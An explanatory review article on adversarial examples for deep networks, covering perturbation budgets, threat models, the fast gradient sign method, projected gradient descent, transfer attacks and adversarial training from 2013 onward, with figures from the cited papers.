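# Adversarial Examples as a Way to Test and Improve Deep Networks

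## What adversarial examples are and what they are used for

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, includes two pictures of a pig that a person cannot tell apart. An image-recognition network labels the original "pig" but labels the copy "airliner", because the copy contains faint noise calculated to mislead that network.

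*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this kind of attack "evasion" and mentions demonstrations on spam filters from 2004, nine years before Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as an ordinary picture and however much it was altered. Most research uses a narrower definition because it can be measured.

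### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier takes an input, gives a score to each of a fixed list of answers (the classes), and outputs the class with the highest score. For an image, the input x is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The network has adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. The loss is a number that measures how bad the scores are when the right answer is y. It is near zero when the network gives y almost all the probability, and large when the network is confidently wrong.

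Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, θ. A computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The computer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training adjusts θ to make loss(θ, x, y) small. An attacker uses the same loss but keeps θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the input that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) large. To find it, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to x, which has one entry per pixel value. If the entry for some value is +2, brightening that value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss. If the entry is −0.5, darkening the value by 0.01 adds about 0.005. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, computes this one just as efficiently. Anyone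 with a copy of the network can therefore calculate, for every pixel value at once, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss.

### The formal definition and the budget

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, give the definition that most of the field uses. Let x be an input with correct label y, and let f(x)_c be the score that the classifier gives to class c. A change δ is a successful adversarial perturbation if

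argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The left-hand condition means that the top-scoring class is no longer the correct one. In the other condition, the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The altered input x + δ is the adversarial example. The definition assumes, though no formula can check this, that every change within the budget preserves the true label. If a change of size ε could turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model that still predicted "3" would count as robust even though it was wrong.

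The two most common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A limit on the ℓ∞ norm allows quite different changes from a limit on the ℓ2 norm.

The most common budget in the literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because attackers clip the result to the range a real image can have, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. A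 small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with up to 17 settings for each, there are roughly 10^3780 permitted versions of one picture, which is too many to test them all.

In the ℓ2 norm, the usual limit for images of that size is 0.5. The attacker could change one value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255 each. Changing every value by the full eight steps would give an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the limit.

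Budgets depend on the images, and three collections recur throughout this research:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", with 10,000 of them set aside for testing.
- ImageNet holds more than 14 million labelled photographs, of which researchers mostly use a selection covering 1,000 classes.

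The standard ℓ∞ limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ImageNet. The limit can be much larger for MNIST. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed changes of 0.25, a quarter of the range, on the grounds that nearly every pixel in a scanned digit is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the result.

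A norm only roughly measures how different two images look to a person. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left a slightly grainy goldfinch. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection programs catch nearly all the images that one standard attack produces with a budget of 8/255, so changes of that size are easier to detect than the number may suggest. This helps a system that screens its inputs with a detector, but only until attackers learn to fool the detector too. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detection methods in that way.

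### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model even for work unrelated to security, because a claim that a model is "robust" cannot be refuted until someone specifies what it is supposed to be robust to.

An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the model must give a particular wrong answer, such as labeling the pig an airliner. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, and may have a limited number of tries. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for attacks in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not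 its weights. Black-box attacks are more practical, but most testing is white-box because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold.

Researchers dispute whether small-norm budgets describe any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues argue that they mostly do not. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but doesn't need to hide the alteration from viewers, who will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border. Such an attacker can make changes far outside any ε budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded model is "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum standard. They argue that a model robust to small changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail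 against realistic attacks too. The criticism from Gilmer and colleagues is strong against papers that promise security, but much weaker against research that uses small changes to study how a network works, which they explicitly exclude from it.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change δ the attacker could make within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted changes include leaving the input unaltered.

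Robust accuracy is harder to compute than clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible at scale. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images. The network that led Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23%. A standard set of attacks put its robust accuracy at 66.58%, and a further attack lowered that to 66.56%, though the true value may be lower. Proving that no permitted change to a given image alters the output provides a lower limit, but it is often very loose.

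### Two ways to fail

The pig that becomes an airliner is a case of over-sensitivity: the right answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. Models can also fail in the opposite direction. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give a pair of sentences:

- "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880."
- "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

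Suppose the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The upper sentence answers it, but the lower one doesn't, because it is about a different man and year. A system that matches keywords answers "Chicago" for both sentences. Jia and Liang call this over-stability, meaning that the model's answer stays the same when the right answer changes. Image researchers usually call it excessive invariance.

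Tramèr and colleagues describe both failures in one notation using an oracle O, which gives the true label of any input and is in practice a panel of people. Here x is an input that the model f classifies correctly, and x* is an altered version of x within the budget. Over-sensitivity means that f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x). Over-stability means that f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x), provided x* still has a recognisable label.

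| | Model's answer stays | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer stays** | Correct | Over-sensitivity |
| **True answer changes** | Over-stability | Correct, if the new answer is the right one |

A test in one row of the table gives no information about the failure in the other row. Consider a "classifier" that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image. No attacker can change its output, so it has no over-sensitivity at any perturbation size. It is also as over-stable as a model can be, because it still answers "cat" when someone replaces the cat in an image with a truck. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%, because a tenth of the test images are cats. Someone who saw only the gap between those figures would think the classifier was perfectly robust. Now take a program that scrambles the exact pixel values of an image and uses the result to pick one of the ten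 classes. Almost any alteration, meaningful or not, changes its answer about nine times in ten. This program would be useless as a classifier, but it would do well on a test that checked only whether the output changes when the meaning does.

### Measuring, diagnosing and training

Researchers put adversarial examples to three uses, and in each of them ordinary test data or random noise would do a different job.

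Adversarial examples are most commonly used for measurement. An ordinary test estimates how often a model fails on inputs drawn from some source, and every model gets the same inputs. In an adversarial test, the inputs depend on the model. The slides *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019) show the difference in one line of code, which evaluates the model on A(x_test, model), the output of an attack A, instead of on x_test. This estimates the worst case, which random trials are bad at finding. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search may find one quickly, but it doesn't measure how often the failure would occur by itself.

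Diagnosis means finding out what a model reacts to. A model can score well on a test set by relying on patterns that happen to hold for most of its questions, and the score alone will not reveal this. With a matched pair such as the Tesla sentences, the researcher knows what changed and whether the answer should change, so an error points to a particular weakness. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, named their two sets of tests accordingly, "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Random edits are a poor substitute, especially in language, where replacing one word may or may not change the meaning, so the right answer isn't known in advance.

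Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and making new examples as the network changes. Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation, but it gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST. A network of the type they used, trained normally, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they made against it. The error rate was 86.2% after training with every pixel randomly moved up or down by the maximum amount allowed, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from within that limit. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

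Noise does so little because its effects mostly cancel. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can shift the loss by one unit, an attacker who changes every pixel in the harmful direction raises the loss by 784 units. Random changes raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, so the total change is typically about 28 units (the square root of 784) and is as likely to help the network as to hurt it. Training on noise therefore rarely includes the inputs that would fool the network.

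## 2013 to 2016: the discovery and the first training on adversarial examples

Before 2013, researchers generally assumed that a network that did well on new test images would also be stable close to its training images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) spelled out the assumption that, within a small radius of any training image, the network should still give the right class a high probability. This seemed safe because a tiny change to the pixels in a picture of a car does not make it a picture of something else. Recognising the same car from a new viewpoint seemed harder, since that changes nearly every pixel.

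### Earlier attacks on spam and malware filters

Security researchers had less reason to expect stability, since spam attacks had worked in 2004 against linear filters, which score a message by adding up a weight for each word. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers misspelled incriminating words and added words typical of legitimate mail, starting with the words that carried the largest weights to keep the number of changes small. Defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, which forced spammers to change more words.

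Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of them past a nonlinear version. Biggio and Roli consider this result misleading because the attack suited linear classifiers, which have a fixed weight for each feature that an attacker can exploit. With a nonlinear classifier, an attacker can instead compute the gradient at any given input to learn which features to change.

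*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, made this into a general attack. The classifier gives each file x a score g(x), which is positive if the file looks malicious. The attack moves x in small steps that lower g, and pulls x back whenever its distance from the original exceeds the attacker's limit. In the PDF test, x was a list of counts for about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labeled by the real classifier.

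Neural networks at first looked much more robust in the same test. Their score was almost flat over much of the input space, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, and the attack succeeded far more often. The evading files had existed all along, but the search had not found them using the gradient alone. Later researchers called this problem gradient masking.

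### Searching for the smallest change

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned about each class, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network misclassify it. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly.

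For an image x with n pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, they posed the problem

minimise ‖δ‖₂  subject to  f(x + δ) = l  and  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where f gives the network's label. The second condition, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel value valid. There is no fixed budget ε here, because the search itself looks for the smallest change that works. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they solved an easier problem:

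minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)  subject to  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The loss is small when the network is confident in the wrong label l. The number c controls how heavily large changes to the image are penalised. If c is too high, δ stays small but the label does not change, and if c is too low, the label changes but δ is larger than necessary. The researchers tried different values of c to find a small change that still made the network output l. For each value they used L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from a series of gradients. This works well but is slow, since every image needs many gradient calculations.

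They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Random noise was far less harmful. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

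### Transfer to other networks

To check whether these failures were accidents of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one MNIST classifier on others. Examples made for a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units 6.6% of the time. Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

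Some of the other figures in this experiment are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. The examples made for the 100-unit network produced a 21.1% error rate on a heavily constrained linear classifier, but that classifier already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The same examples did transfer to a less constrained linear classifier, where the error rate rose from 6.7% on the unaltered images to 28.9%.

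A second experiment separated the effect of a network's design from that of its training data. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different designs on one half, and a third network, with the same design as the first, on the other half. They then altered test images to fool the first network and measured how often the other two misclassified them. They repeated the test after scaling each change up to a size of 0.1.

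| Altered images | Errors: different design, same half of the data | Errors: same design, other half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adversarial changes (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial changes stretched to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the network trained on other data, though they fooled it more than twice as often as noise did. The poor transfer is unsurprising because the search stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's boundary between two classes, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. When the changes were enlarged to less than twice their original size, 43% of them fooled the second network. The two networks had no training images in common, so the direction of the harmful change must depend on something more general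 than the particular training images.

Szegedy and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. Multiplied together, the eight limits allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. They noted that limits this large do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small ones would have ruled them out.

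### The first training experiment

In an often forgotten experiment from the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on a mix of ordinary images and adversarial examples drawn from a pool. They kept replacing random parts of the pool with new examples made to fool the current network. The test error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%. A network of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights), and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

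The gain over dropout comes to roughly ten images in a test set of 10,000, and the researchers called their results preliminary. Altering only the input images brought no improvement. They had to adversarially alter the output of each layer and train the layers above on the result. They reported only the error on ordinary digits, so the experiment did not show whether the trained network had become harder to fool. Making enough examples with L-BFGS to test this on a large network would have taken a great deal of computation.

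### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas many people had assumed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Their explanation also led to an attack that needed much less computation.

Take a classifier that computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights, and decides between two classes by the sign of the score. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by

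w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose each δᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε. Each term is then largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, so the best choice is δ = ε·sign(w). This raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if the weights have average magnitude m. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

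A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.17. In a logistic classifier, a score of 4.8 gives one class a probability of more than 99%. The adversarial change would move that score to −4.8 and give the other class the same probability, while the random change would make almost no difference. If the image were twice as wide and twice as tall, with weights of the same size, the adversarial shift would be four times as large and the random one only twice as large.

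Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. The popular rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged.

### The fast gradient sign method

If the loss is nearly linear close to an image, the attacker can treat it as if it were exactly linear. For a small change δ,

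loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓloss(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓloss is the gradient with respect to the input. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the second as large as possible. This is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights, and it has the same solution:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down depending on which direction raises the loss, and needs only one gradient calculation. For a linear two-class classifier, it gives the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For deeper networks the method is an approximation, but a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 still misclassified 87% of the altered images at ε = 0.1, with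 an average confidence of about 97% in the wrong answers.

The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues found further support when they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer held over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which fits badly with the comparison to rational numbers. Broad regions also help explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, a direction that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in another.

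To test this, they gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds only to inputs near stored points, the figure was 54.3%. That is still far more than chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not account for every shared mistake. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) dispute that linearity is the main cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, they argue that small changes succeed mainly because a network's two highest scores are often nearly tied.

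Transfer also let attackers fool systems they could not inspect. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that adversarial examples transferred between quite different kinds of model. On MNIST, a decision tree misclassified 87% of the examples made for logistic regression, a linear model. Deep networks were the most resistant, misclassifying between about 1% and 12% of the examples made for other kinds of model. The changes allowed in this comparison were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range per pixel for some of the models, so these rates are weak evidence about faint changes to photographs. The researchers also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, sending each 800 queries and training a substitute model on the answers. Examples made for the substitute fooled the Amazon classifier 96% of the time and the Google classifier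 89% of the time.

### Training with the fast gradient sign method

With an attack this cheap, it became practical to make new adversarial examples at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks to minimise

α·loss(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y)), y),

with α = 0.5, so that ordinary and adversarial images counted equally.

The linear classifier shows what this asks of a model. Write y = +1 or −1 for the right class, so that y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct. The worst change lowers this quantity by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Training on adversarial examples alone then means minimising

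log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

In the CIFAR-10 calculation above, ε‖w‖₁ is 9.6. The loss becomes small only when the score favours the right class by clearly more than 9.6, so training must either raise the score or shrink the weights.

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the ordinary test error of a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial examples to decide when to stop training. The average test error over five runs was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training, which overfitted. The 0.782% average was the best result reported for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. Unlike Szegedy and colleagues,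 the researchers usually got the best results by altering the input rather than the hidden layers. When the hidden layers were altered, networks whose units had no upper limit made their activations very large, so that the changes no longer mattered.

The same training improved robustness much more than ordinary accuracy, cutting the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was fooled, its average confidence was still high, at 81.4%. Examples made for the original, undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with its own gradients, and this result looks more important in hindsight. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do better than one working from a different network, so the trained network's gradients may have become a poor guide to its weaknesses.

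### Label leaking and multi-step attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier from Google. They replaced half of the images in each training batch with adversarial ones. They drew the perturbation size ε at random for each image, up to 16 steps out of 255, because a network trained with a single ε became robust only to that value.

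Their first surprise was a network that did better under attack. After training with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of the clean images correctly but 88.7% of the FGSM images at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to calculate the gradient, and the resulting pattern is simple and predictable. The network can therefore learn to recognise the pattern and read the label from it. They advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness. In their own main experiments they used a variant that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely:

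x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y_LL)),

where y_LL is that class. This needs no knowledge of the true label, and the leaking disappeared.

Against this attack, training seemed to work very well. At ε = 16, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training on random noise again gave no protection. But the gains almost vanished when the attacker took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one. Against the multi-step version of the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, the trained network got 1.5% of images right and an ordinary network 0.7%. Against multi-step FGSM, the trained network got 23.2% right, slightly fewer than the ordinary network's 25.9%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but it took a lot of computation and didn't help. They suspected that it needed much larger networks.

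Kurakin and colleagues found that stronger attacks transferred less well. Between two separately trained copies of Inception v3, 56% of successful FGSM examples transferred, but only 13% of those from the multi-step least-likely-class attack did. They concluded that their network had some indirect protection against attackers who could not see inside it. A similar pattern appears in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), where one-step adversarial images survived being printed and photographed better than multi-step ones. Many small steps seem to produce a change fitted closely to one network and one exact set of pixel values.

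### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this conclusion was too optimistic. A network can achieve a low loss on single-step examples by becoming robust, so that no change within the budget does much harm. It can also do so if its loss surface curves sharply around each image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless examples. The training objective favors both outcomes equally, because the network's weights determine the attack as well as the answer.

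Tramèr and colleagues found strong signs of the second outcome in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The network misclassified 26.6% of single-step examples made with its own gradients at ε = 16/256, but 36.3% of those made for Inception v4, an undefended network. They then changed the attack so that it first moves every pixel up or down at random by half of ε, which takes the image out of the sharply curved region, and uses the other half for an ordinary gradient step. The error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps produced only 58.3% errors, so the network's own gradient was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

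To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the adversarial training examples from other networks, which had been trained beforehand and were then left unchanged. Because these examples do not depend on the weights of the network being trained, that network cannot weaken them. For each batch, the method generates adversarial examples from either the current network or one of the fixed ones. Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For the larger of their two designs, Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate under these attacks was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the ensemble method. The error on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The ensemble-trained network also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, when attackers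 could not yet inspect it.

The method did not help against attackers with full access. Error rates under multi-step attacks and the random-step attack were about the same as after ordinary single-step training. Adding the random step to the training attack was not enough either: an MNIST network trained that way classified more than 90% of random-step examples correctly, but only 18% under a 20-step attack. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) later showed how misleading a single-step test can be. Its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 85.3% accurate on FGSM examples but 10.4% accurate under projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

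Single-step training does not always fail this badly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. At larger ε, it found that plain FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD, so it used PGD examples for training from the start. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) later obtained resistance to multi-step attacks by adding penalty terms to the single-step loss.

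## From 2017: robust training as a game between attacker and defender

Networks trained on single-step attacks resisted those attacks but were still fooled by stronger ones. In 2017 a group at MIT proposed first specifying everything the attacker may do, then training the network against the worst of it. This makes training a game in which the defender chooses the weights, the attacker chooses the changes to the inputs, and each player's best choice depends on the other's. Spam researchers had been analysing games like this since 2004.

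### Spammers and spam filters

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues assigned gains and losses to each player. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses one unit for each word added to it, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter gains one unit for each correct decision, loses one for each spam message it lets through, and loses at least ten for each legitimate message it blocks.

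The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, a linear model that weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The spammer's best plan is to add the most innocent-looking words first, until the message passes. A filter designed to counter this plan can estimate, for each incoming message, the chance that a spammer produced it by disguising some other message, and count that chance as evidence of spam.

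On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer added words to them and all 481 afterward. The filter designed to handle such tampering missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

That filter had the advantage of having exact information about how the spammer would behave. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the players never reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The spammer added innocent-looking words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, the spammer switched to other words, and the first set began to look innocent again. The filter's average score alternated between two values.

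Another difficulty is deciding who moves first. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that the spam filter's designer does, because a spammer can test messages against the filter before sending them. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and responds. The designer therefore has to choose the weights that will work best after the spammer has responded to them.

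Their sender also has its own aims: it wants a low spam score with as little change to its messages as possible, but doesn't seek to harm the filter for its own sake. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 emails at a time, tested them on later mail from four collections, and counted how often one method did significantly better than another. Their best version beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. It beat a version that assumed a purely hostile sender by 48 to 9, but beat a method in which both sides move simultaneously by only 16 to 14. In these tests, describing the sender's aims correctly mattered more than the order of moves.

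### The min-max objective

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Aleksander Mądry and four colleagues at MIT, nevertheless assumed a purely hostile attacker. In a zero-sum game of this kind, one player gains exactly what the other loses. The objective is

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The expression inside the brackets is the attack on each image. The outer part is training: find the weights θ for which this worst loss is smallest on average. The attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, so the defender is again the leader and the attacker the follower.

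Earlier methods solve the formula's inner problem approximately. FGSM, for instance, treats the loss as linear. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. However, an attack may not find the true maximum, so a small loss under attack doesn't guarantee this.

### Projected gradient descent

The MIT researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. One step is

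xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the allowed region. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by moving each pixel value up or down by a random amount of at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
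4. Return any value that has left the allowed region to the nearest allowed value. With an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping it to within ε of the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, with seven repetitions. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and the random start moves it to 125. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, where it remains. If the gradient changes sign halfway, the later steps lower the value again, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make. Each update of the weights takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

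Since the loss has many separate peaks, PGD could easily stop at a low one. To check whether it did, the MIT researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the allowed region, but reached almost the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would find a much higher loss. The experiment could not rule out a few high, isolated peaks that gradients rarely lead to.

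### Why train on the worst case found?

Once PGD has found a harmful change δ*, training computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ* with respect to the weights, as though δ* were fixed. This seems to overlook the attacker's ability to respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem explains why it can still work. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted δ. Suppose that the set of permitted changes is compact (closed and bounded), that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and that a single change δ* is the worst. Then

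∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

A tiny change in the weights shifts the worst attack, δ*, only slightly. Because δ* already maximized the loss, this shift adds almost nothing to it, so the gradient is the same as if δ* were fixed.

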